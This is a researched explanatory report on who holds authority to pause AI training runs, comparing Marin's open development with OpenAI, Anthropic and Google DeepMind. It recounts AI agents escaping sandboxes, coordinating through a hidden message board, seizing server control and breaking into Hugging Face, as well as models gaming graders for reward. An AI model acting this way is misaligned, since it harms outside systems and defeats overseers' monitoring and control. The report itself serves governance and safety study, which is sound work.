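# Who decides to pause a training run when model development happens entirely in public

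## What does it mean to develop a model in public, and what can be paused?

A training run produces a large AI model by using hundreds or thousands of chips for days or months to set the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Most developers do this work in private and show the public only the finished product. A few projects practice open development, in which anyone can read the code and data, follow measurements during training, and join the debate about what to try next, starting with the first experiment. If a partly trained model starts to look dangerous, somebody needs the authority to stop the run, but stopping may do little good when outsiders already have copies of the work.

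### What happens in a training run

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. For leading systems, it lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve later predictions. The average error is the *loss*, and each round of adjustment is a step. Marin, an open-development project that began at Stanford University, finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model on 5 November 2026. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that the run covered 18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million tokens a step, which works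 out to about 390,000 steps.

Engineers plot the loss against the number of steps as a *loss curve*, which falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A spike that does not subside usually means the computation has gone wrong. At intervals the software also saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model from which training can resume, so stopping is fairly routine. While training an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, Marin's engineers saw loss spikes around step 80,000 that they could not suppress. They went back to the checkpoint from that step, tried two repairs that failed, then changed the model's architecture and continued without spikes. Later they discarded 32,000 steps because of faults in the data and resumed from step 160,000. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes training software that can pause a run, restart it or move it to different machines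 and still reproduce the same result bit for bit.

Post-training comes after pretraining and turns a general text predictor into a model that follows instructions and completes tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. No human has to judge an answer when a program can check it, as in mathematics or coding.

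The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a growing share of recent capability gains comes from post-training, which needs less computation than pretraining, and from extra computation at the time of use. So a dangerous skill may well appear after pretraining has ended, when there may be no single run to stop. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, counts more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, a smaller Marin model. The released version has a family tree of 14 models connected by four training techniques.

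The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so engineers can learn little from it about any one skill. To measure specific skills, they run evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks given to a checkpoint. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could seriously help someone with tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Engineers have to interpret the results. At one point, Marin's 32-billion-parameter model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on a test of school mathematics. The engineers traced the failure to their own training data, which accidentally included the test's questions in an unusual format. When they posed the questions in that format, the model did much better.

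### Open weights, open source and open development

Developers use the word "open" for very different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse.

*Open weights* means that anyone can download a model's finished parameters and run it on their own machines. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a current example. The developer may still keep private how it made the model. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that such a release is "open distribution", in which people can run the model but cannot find out what went into it or why it behaves as it does.

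*Open source*, in the strict sense, adds the training data and training code, so that others can study or replicate the work. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) puts Olmo 3, a reasoning model from the research institute Ai2, in this class. Such models are uncommon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the official open-source definition and found none whose developer had published the account of the training data that the definition requires.

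*Open development* means sharing the work as it happens. The seven levels of access rank only what a developer hands over, so a model can reach the top level after a year of complete secrecy. At Marin, the current example, an experiment begins as a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where its proposer writes down the expected result before anyone runs it. Under Marin's guidelines, reviewers then look at the code and the output of a small trial, and the page links to live measurements from the full run. For the 535-billion-parameter model, the team also published a forecast of the final score, extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Anyone could follow the run live and judge whether it was on course.

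Of the three, only open development lets the general public see a problem before the model is finished. With open weights or open source, outsiders start looking on release day. When the loss spikes appeared in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, people outside the team noticed and wrote in. Some thought the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. The team adopted a safeguard that one researcher suggested from another open project, but it did not remove the spikes.

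That was also a numerical fault of the kind that shows up on a loss curve, whereas a dangerous capability may not be visible there. Outsiders can learn that one is forming only if somebody runs the right evaluation on an unfinished checkpoint. The project can run the evaluation itself and publish the result, or it can publish the checkpoint for others to evaluate, but then a possibly dangerous model is already public.

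### Halt, hold and withdrawal

"Pausing" a model can mean any of these acts:

- A *halt* stops the computation.
- A *hold* stops publication. Training may go on, but the developer keeps checkpoints or results back.
- A *withdrawal* takes down something that is already public.

In a hypothetical case, a public project uploads a checkpoint every Friday. On the Wednesday of the tenth week, a volunteer tests the latest file and finds that the model can write working attacks on a common type of industrial controller. An engineer stops the job within the hour. The team agrees to upload nothing more, and the hosting site removes Friday's file at the team's request. But 600 people downloaded that file over the weekend, and it contains more than nine-tenths of the model's training so far. The halt and the hold have worked, but the withdrawal has not, because anyone with enough chips can still continue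 the training using the file, the public code and the public data.

The team could have held without halting, continuing to train while keeping the results private. The project would then have been an ordinary private laboratory until the hold ended. The team could also have halted without holding. In that case it might have published the volunteer's findings in full, and everyone who downloaded the file would have learned what it could be used for.

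A halt is easy to reverse because training can resume from the last checkpoint, but it loses time on expensive machines. Dial writes that the plan for Marin's large run allowed about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days of buffer before a December deadline. Under that plan, a three-week halt would have meant missing the deadline or training a lesser model.

Existing rules for open models rely mostly on the hold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells developers to suspend or postpone release whenever a model crosses a red line, until they have evaluated it again. This assumes that the model stays private until a release date. A project that publishes as it goes may have dozens of releases, or none that anyone recognises as the decisive one. It would have to decide early which checkpoints need testing before they are published, and who reads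 the results.

Withdrawal is the weakest of the three once weights are public. Hosting sites can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that if a model turns out to be unacceptable after release, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem because nobody can undo the release.

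Some developers have tried to control released weights by contract. Lambert notes that Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, though the fourth generation moved to a permissive licence. Courts have tested few licence terms of this sort. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that licences can do much here, pointing to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

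By contrast, a developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw it after release. In 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, as Stanford HAI recounts. The order could take effect because customers had only ever reached the models through Anthropic's own service.

### Being able to stop a run and having the right to

Anyone who controls the chips can stop a run, whether that is an engineer with a login, the owner of the data centre, or a donor whose grant pays for the machines. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to choose whether to stop it, and people can have the control without the right, or the right without the control. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run started on "preemptible" chips, spare capacity that the cloud provider could take back whenever another customer needed it. The provider could therefore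 interrupt the run, but it would not have been making a decision about the model. The team eventually moved to reserved machines because the supply had become unreliable. Conversely, a safety committee may have full authority to order a halt but lack the access needed to carry it out.

The committee's position is worse than it sounds, because a modern run continues when nobody is attending to it. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin's large run recovers from hardware failures automatically, and so smoothly that the team has not needed a pager system for on-call engineers. Someone with access has to halt the run deliberately, and the halt has to last. If one engineer stops the job on safety grounds, a colleague who disagrees can restart it from the last checkpoint. The dispute will be settled only if both accept who has the right to decide.

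When a run has technical trouble, the people who are able to pause it usually also have the right to, and this works well. The engineer on duty sees the loss climb, stops the job and looks for the bug. Everybody on the team wants the run to succeed and can agree that recovery means the loss returning to its predicted path. A mistaken halt wastes some hours of computation.

A safety pause has few of these features. The evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which may take a biologist or a security specialist to interpret, and it will often be ambiguous. The possible harm falls mainly on people outside the project. There may be no repair, so the pause could end with the team abandoning a model that works as intended. The engineers closest to the run are also under pressure to finish it. Dial acknowledges this pressure in explaining the design of Marin's large model, saying there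 was "substantial utility" in minimising the risk that the run would fail or not complete by December. That is a sensible aim for the person responsible for the architecture, but it is also a reason to have somebody else make the decision on a safety pause, or at least share it, and to make sure the engineers will carry it out.

### What private developers can take for granted

Safety practice at AI companies relies heavily on keeping some things private for a time. A company can test a model while nobody outside has the weights, give auditors access first, and then release it in stages to larger groups. If someone finds a hazard later, the company can patch the model or pull it from distribution. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these options with the quick and irreversible spread of open weights. The company can also run filters and monitors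 around the model, but anyone who holds the weights can switch these off.

The privacy also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are built, tested and safeguarded, especially those that companies use only internally. The protection also lasts only while the weights stay secure, because a thief who had them would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model. The report identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

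A private developer normally has some time after finding a problem before others find it, and can use that time to check the result, warn the people at risk or prepare a fix. A developer working in the open gives up that time, because the worrying test result, the argument over what it means and the checkpoint that produced it may all become public at once.

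## How do companies that train in private decide to pause?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training on safety grounds and published several accounts of what it had done. Two events led to the decision. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Astra, a different model still in development, had then done so well on hacking tests that OpenAI thought it might need much stronger safeguards.

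### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the trouble to ordinary training runs in May, when an agent that could not finish its task tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages, and accidentally left a file there. Within days other agents were leaving notes for one another on the server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

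On 27 June a security monitor flagged agents that were probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator control, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again. They guessed that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the site's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

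Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, connected the two the next day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the message board meant. The staff on call in June had a warning and could have had the run stopped, but they misjudged the warning.

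### The pause of August 2026

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each run before letting it resume. The evidence about Astra came about two weeks later. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

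OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has "Critical" as its top threshold. A model can reach it by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them, with no human involved. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, was one level lower, at "High".

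OpenAI paused some training of Astra, along with all other internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also decided to delay the release and voluntarily told the US administration, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the extent of the halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The post gives no dates for the halt, but a later post places it after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It first wanted to use smaller runs to learn how the models behaved, check whether the safeguards worked,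 and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI did not publish a score or test result that would allow the largest run to start.

The company did publish a firmer rule for everyday alarms. When monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff let a run continue while they were unsure what an alarm meant. Under the new rule, they should pause the run in that situation. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity being monitored.

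OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built an internal version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

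The same post includes some evidence for going ahead. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but the result comes from a single designed situation and doesn't show everything the model might do in a larger run.

By 11 September the model was on the market as GPT-6 Astra, and Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A wider halt seems to have begun on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use on its top models after another escape from a sandbox, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary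 of a report in The Verge. On 18 November OpenAI published further safeguards. Training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### Who held the decision at OpenAI

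The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone they designate. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Its members serve one-year terms, and the company's leadership appoints them and the chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under a fast track for urgent cases, the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

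That is the written procedure, but OpenAI did not say in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September who made the decision, what the advisory group recommended or whether the board took part.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the text before any model got that far. In August the company stopped part of Astra's development, continued the rest under new controls, and promised to revise the framework later. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the result was still preliminary and that the new controls were the missing safeguards. A stricter reader would have expected all work on the model to stop, but the framework leaves the interpretation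 to the company it is supposed to restrain.

The threshold would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident either, because Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, was not involved in the intrusion.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research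 on leading models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some further commitments that apply only if competitors do the same.

Anthropic's policy no longer obliges it to pause, but it still can. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to appoint some of the company's directors, the right to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These additions strengthen the checking of evidence but do not give the Trust a right to stop a run.

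Anthropic's record in 2026 is more active than its policy requires. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three interventions in reinforcement learning:

- In February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to earn rewards by tricking the grading process, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.
- In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults and reinstated them only after repair.
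- In the summer it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, after disclosing on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems during outside evaluations.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that most of the training had resumed by the end of August, although some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Each time, staff acted on a fault they had seen in training or testing, not on a capability threshold. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Human judgement had failed in much the same way at OpenAI in June.

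At Google DeepMind the decision-maker is harder to identify. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns an "appropriate governance function" to judge whether a deployment's remaining risk is acceptable, without naming its members. The framework requires safeguards such as monitoring and safety training for external use and some internal use, but expressly exempts further development from them. The weights must still be protected against theft during development. A worrying result midway through training would therefore lead first to an assessment, a response plan and perhaps tighter security, and the run could continue in the meantime. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds little external accountability and calls the governance section "thin", which is a fair description of a single paragraph.

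### What confidentiality did at each step

OpenAI could choose what to reveal about Astra and when, because nobody outside had the model, the logs or the test results.

| Step | What stayed private | What OpenAI gained |
|---|---|---|
| First results, early August | The scores and the model | Several days to consult experts on a preliminary finding |
| Announcement, 7 August | The test tasks and Astra's attack methods | A public warning that gave attackers little to use |
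| Training halt | Its full extent, until 18 August | Time to rebuild security before explaining the halt |
| Confirmation, 1 September | Details of the two newly found flaws | Time for the software's maintainers to prepare repairs |

A company that trains in private has time to check a preliminary result, and if it finds a mistake, it can resume training without alarming anyone. OpenAI used little of that time, going public within a day of reaching its conclusion, while it was still unsure. It probably benefited more from being able to keep the attack methods private.

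Before August, secrecy was mostly harmful. Only OpenAI could see the agents' message board, and it failed to recognize the board's significance for weeks. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that close reading of agent logs was "101 of agent monitoring." If the logs had been public, an outside reader might have understood them sooner. But the agents had also posted working credentials for Hugging Face's production system on the board, so publishing the logs would have exposed those credentials to everyone.

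### Trusting the company's own tests

Most of what outsiders knew about Astra during the pause came from OpenAI. The company set the threshold, ran the tests, judged that the model had crossed the threshold, and then judged its own safeguards good enough to continue. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security firm and wants outside oversight because AI companies had spent more than a year urging safeguards on others and "didn't do it themselves". *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks.

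Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, made the narrower complaint that nobody could tell whether the new security rules were adequate while OpenAI withheld a full account of the hack. The later technical report supplied much of that account. The capability tests are harder to make public. OpenAI distrusted Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark because the model might have trained on the answers, and it got cleaner evidence from a test it built and ran itself.

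The executives who make the final decision on a pause are also accountable for its costs, which adds to the doubt. Heath suggests that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly traded when it announced the halt and the extra computing costs, and he raises the same question about Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public.

The companies reply that they do let outsiders check. OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of the Hugging Face investigation. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess how the models had behaved and publish their own report. Anthropic also planned to have METR review its incidents. An independent published report is real evidence because its writers can contradict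 the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises third-party capability testing only when the company thinks a model warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". The investigators of the Hugging Face incident arrived after the intrusion was over. They could criticise the company's judgement, but the framework gives outside evaluators no vote on whether a run stops or resumes.

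## Who can stop a run in today's open projects?

At Marin, as elsewhere, anyone who controls the chips can stop a run, but the project's contributor guidelines don't make anyone responsible for deciding when a run has become unsafe. Outsiders can argue about a run in public, but, like the evaluators OpenAI invites in, they have no vote.

### How Marin approves an experiment

Marin's written procedure deals mainly with how an experiment starts. Under Marin's guidelines, the proposer uses a public GitHub page, called an *issue*, to describe the planned change, the model sizes and the measurements that will count, and to predict the outcome. In the guidelines' example, someone compares three optimizers (the methods that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights) and predicts that one will be faster.

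The proposer then submits the code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the project's main code. The accompanying small trial has to fit on a local graphics chip, and a dry run lets reviewers estimate the cost of the full experiment before they approve it. Outsiders can submit pull requests too. According to Marin's contributing guide, newcomers should ask for a review in a channel on the chat service Discord or alert a maintainer, someone who can accept changes.

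The guidelines do not specify who must approve a run, or whether one that will occupy hundreds of chips for months needs more approval than a small one. They also place the review before the large computation, when reviewers have only the code and the output of a tiny model. Reviewers can catch a bug or an excessive budget at that stage, but a dangerous capability would not show up in a model that small. The guidelines do not require anyone to decide later whether the run should continue.

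A volunteer who found something alarming in a Marin checkpoint would presumably open an issue. Every issue needs a type label (bug, documentation, infrastructure or experiment) and a priority, the most urgent of which is "Should be done this week". By comparison, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Marin designed its labels for ordinary software work, and news of a dangerous model would surely travel faster on Discord, but the guidelines don't cover what the person who received it should do next.

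Marin's engineers are used to making decisions after a training run has started. According to the project's account of its 8-billion-parameter model, the team did not plan some phases of training in advance and chose them as schedules and the supply of data changed. The project calls this style "Tootsie Roll", which means starting from a sound recipe, measuring a great deal and making changes mid-run. A team that works this way finds it easy to stop and rethink, which would help in an emergency, but it also tends to make such decisions informally, among the few people closest to the run.

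### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin launched its largest run in August 2026 on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips. Hall says the project had ten full-time staff, up from one a year earlier.

The model is a *mixture of experts*, which means that most of its 535 billion parameters belong to many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. About 23 billion parameters take part in processing any one token. That number determines the cost of training, which laws and company policies sometimes use as a threshold for safety duties. By the usual rule of thumb, each active parameter accounts for six arithmetic operations per token: two when the model makes its prediction, and four when the software works out how to adjust the weights. The plan called for 18.75 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

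6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives the planned training computation as about 2.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Using the 18 trillion tokens that Dial reports for the completed run lowers the estimate to 2.5 × 10²⁴. The same arithmetic gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ for Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model, in which every parameter is active. The 535-billion-parameter model took only about twice as much computation, though it has nearly 17 times as many parameters.

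Dial, who led the design, lists three goals for the run: to produce the best possible model by December, to show that Marin could train large mixtures of experts predictably, and to provide a base for post-training. Safety is not among them. The team did prepare carefully for numerical problems. According to Huxiu, the team first trained four smaller models, using about 1% of the final run's computation, and used them to forecast the large model's loss at each stage. The small models also helped the engineers interpret a common warning sign, a growing *gradient* (the correction the software calculates at each step). In some of the small models, the gradient grew during the first 40% of training and then shrank. If the large model's gradient did the same, the engineers could leave the run alone; if not, they would step in early.

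Huxiu also describes a contingency plan to save the run in case of hardware failures, falling efficiency or delays. If trouble came in the first quarter of the run, the team might train on fewer tokens and adjust the data and learning schedule to suit. The engineers had a public forecast that anyone could compare with a loss curve. A project could register a forecast for dangerous capabilities in the same way, along with the score at which it would stop.

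The team had plenty of occasions for a safety review. Dial's chart of the loss marks five changes the team made during the run: a new way of passing data between chips, two changes to the mixture of training text, and two increases in the length of text the model could handle. Open Athena, the nonprofit behind the project, had announced that pretraining would end on 1 December, but it ended 26 days early, on 5 November, so in hindsight a three-week halt would have fitted within the schedule.

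### Who was able to halt it

Five groups had some practical means of stopping the 535-billion-parameter run:

| Who | How they could have stopped it | What is public about their role |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers with control of the cluster | Stop the job | Hall mentions an on-call rotation |
| Project leads | Tell the engineers to stop | Hall names the people who led the design, the data and the planning |
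| Open Athena | Instruct its employees | Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers |
| The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation | Withdraw its support, if the terms allowed | It gave the computing; the announcement of the gift mentions no conditions |
| CoreWeave, the cloud company | Cut off the machines | Hall names it as the host |

The only related power written into Marin's guidelines is that reviewers can refuse an experiment before it starts. Every power in the table comes from a login, an employment contract or ownership of the machines. That would be enough if everybody agreed, but if the engineer on call and the model's designer disagreed, they would probably have to take the question to Open Athena's management.

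Hall, who founded Marin with the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, missed the preparations for the launch because he was on holiday and then ill for a long time. He is proud that the project "barely missed a beat" without him. That is a healthy sign in a small team, and it means the others could have halted a run without waiting for him to recover. It also shows that the project's large decisions depend little on his formal sign-off.

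The foundation and the cloud host have only crude means of stopping a run. Either could perhaps have cut off all the computing, but the team would then have lost the machines it needed to test the suspect checkpoint. Both could have followed the run as closely as most of the staff because the measurements were public, whereas a cloud company that hosts a private laboratory's run normally sees much less. A donor to an open project can therefore ask informed questions while there is still time to act on the answers, and could make its gift conditional on a right to ask them or to demand a halt.

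None of the five had much reason to want a halt. The engineers had a deadline, Open Athena had promised the largest open and live training run in history, and the foundation had given the chips so that researchers could have a model of this size. The foundation is Jensen Huang's, and he also runs the company that makes those chips. These people may be conscientious and still be slow to treat an ambiguous test result as a reason to stop.

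### Safety in Marin's documents

Neither Marin's guidelines nor its contributing guide contains a safety threshold, a rule for stopping a run or the name of anyone who may order a halt. Marin's documentation has main sections for tutorials, explanation, experiment reports, developers and technical reference, but none for governance or safety. An outside developer's copy of Marin's code repository, as it stood in July 2026, lists a code of conduct and a contributing guide but no security policy, where software projects usually explain how to report a flaw. This is weak evidence about the official repository, which may have a security policy.

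The project tests its models often, though for other purposes. Marin's *Evaluation Overview* describes three kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, tasks in which the model writes an answer, and longer tasks that it carries out as an agent in a sealed software environment. The examples cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and using a computer terminal. None of these examples tests whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Feuer presents Marin's public evaluation policy as a way for anyone to audit the team's claims about its models. By that measure, he puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

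That gap is the best defence of the present arrangement. If anyone can download stronger models, a project that trails them has less reason to fear that its own checkpoint will give someone a new ability. But this defence weakens as the project catches up, and Hall says the aim of the past year was to get as close to the frontier as possible. It would be much easier for Marin to agree on a threshold now than once a model crosses it.

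Marin already has much of the software needed to test for dangerous capabilities during a run. Its standard training software runs multiple-choice evaluations at intervals and publishes the scores automatically, and its developers can add their own lists of tasks. Those tasks could include a dangerous-capability evaluation, although Marin would then publish the results while the run was still going. Outsiders can propose such a test but can't run it on the project's machines themselves, because Marin's instructions for launching evaluations require access to its cluster. They would have to run it on their own chips, using a published checkpoint.

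### The loss spikes of 2025

The clearest record of how Marin decides to stop a run comes from its 32-billion-parameter model, trained in the summer of 2025. By then the team had shrunk to one full-time research engineer, advised by a few doctoral students. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), that engineer kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other things.

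For about 70,000 steps the loss fell much as planned, though with far more spikes than in the 8-billion-parameter model. Liang posted the curve publicly, and outsiders who saw it predicted doom. According to Marin's report on the spikes, though, some "trusted people privately told us that actually things were probably fine."

The team went on. Each spike passed quickly without changing the overall trend, and for the same amount of computation the model was well ahead of its predecessor. But the engineers were worried enough to add safeguards. Marin's retrospective gives the sequence:

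- At around step 56,400 they lowered the cap on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2. Its usual size was about 0.2, and larger values tended to come before a spike.
- At around step 72,200 they added a filter on the updates, the changes that the optimizer actually makes to the weights. It trimmed any update that was more than two standard deviations above the recent average.
- On a tip from Luca Soldaini, a researcher at Ai2, they added a rule from that institute's Olmo project, under which the software skips a step entirely if the update is abnormally large.

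These measures may have made the spikes milder but did not end them. The team also accidentally switched off the filter for a few thousand steps between roughly 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the next problem worse.

Near step 80,000, the run had a spike that the team called the "Bad Spike". It was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss settled at a higher level afterwards. Then spikes began to appear that none of the safeguards could prevent. The engineers returned to the checkpoint from step 80,000 and first tried to repair the optimizer by reconstructing its record of recent updates from the last good checkpoint, which they called "necromancy". The run was stable for a few thousand steps, then became unstable again. Next they replaced the optimizer with a newer one called Muon. It looked promising at first, but they abandoned it when the loss started to climb.

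They concluded that the problem was in the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention compares sets of numbers called queries and keys, and training can become unstable if these grow too large. A technique called QK-Norm rescales them before the comparison. The Olmo team and Google DeepMind had already reported that it helped prevent spikes in large models. Marin's engineers knew this but had left QK-Norm out because they thought their models didn't need it. Their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both trained smoothly without it.

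Now they added it. They kept the weights from step 80,000 to avoid losing the work, and resumed training. The loss jumped at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and showed no more spikes.

### What the public contributed, and who decided

The people who wrote in gave Marin an early warning and one specific safeguard. The remedy that worked also came from outside the team, but more from other laboratories' published research than from comments on the curve. The pessimists were right that the run could not continue as designed, but wrong that it was doomed. The finished model beat Ai2's earlier Olmo 2 model on 32 of 42 tests, according to the Google Open Source Blog. If the commenters could have voted to abandon the run, they might have thrown away a good model.

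The team made every decision itself. It listened to contradictory advice, tried the easier repairs first and took what it called "drastic action" only when those had failed. This was a reasonable way to treat a numerical fault, because the engineers could always undo the damage by going back to a saved checkpoint. Waiting is much riskier with a dangerous capability, because going back to a checkpoint doesn't remove any copies that outsiders have already downloaded.

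The argument over the spikes also ended on its own, because everybody was looking at the same curve and it soon showed who was right. A dispute about danger may never be settled that way. If the team halts, nobody finds out what the model would have done, and those who opposed the halt can go on believing it was unnecessary. Public debate can improve a safety decision by bringing in evidence and expertise the team lacks, but it often won't resolve the disagreement. Somebody still has to decide, and it helps if the project has said beforehand who that is.

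### BLOOM and its ethical charter

An earlier public run had more formal governance. In 2022 BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. According to Huxiu, BigScience published its training logs during the run and reported on progress, system failures and how the engineers dealt with them. It later released the code, intermediate checkpoints and material on the multilingual training data.

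BigScience organised more than a thousand researchers, many of them volunteers, into working groups on subjects including data, model design, evaluation and law. It adopted an ethical charter committing members to values including openness, inclusivity and responsibility, and released BLOOM under a licence that prohibited specific harmful uses. Marin's guidelines contain nothing comparable to the charter or the licence restrictions.

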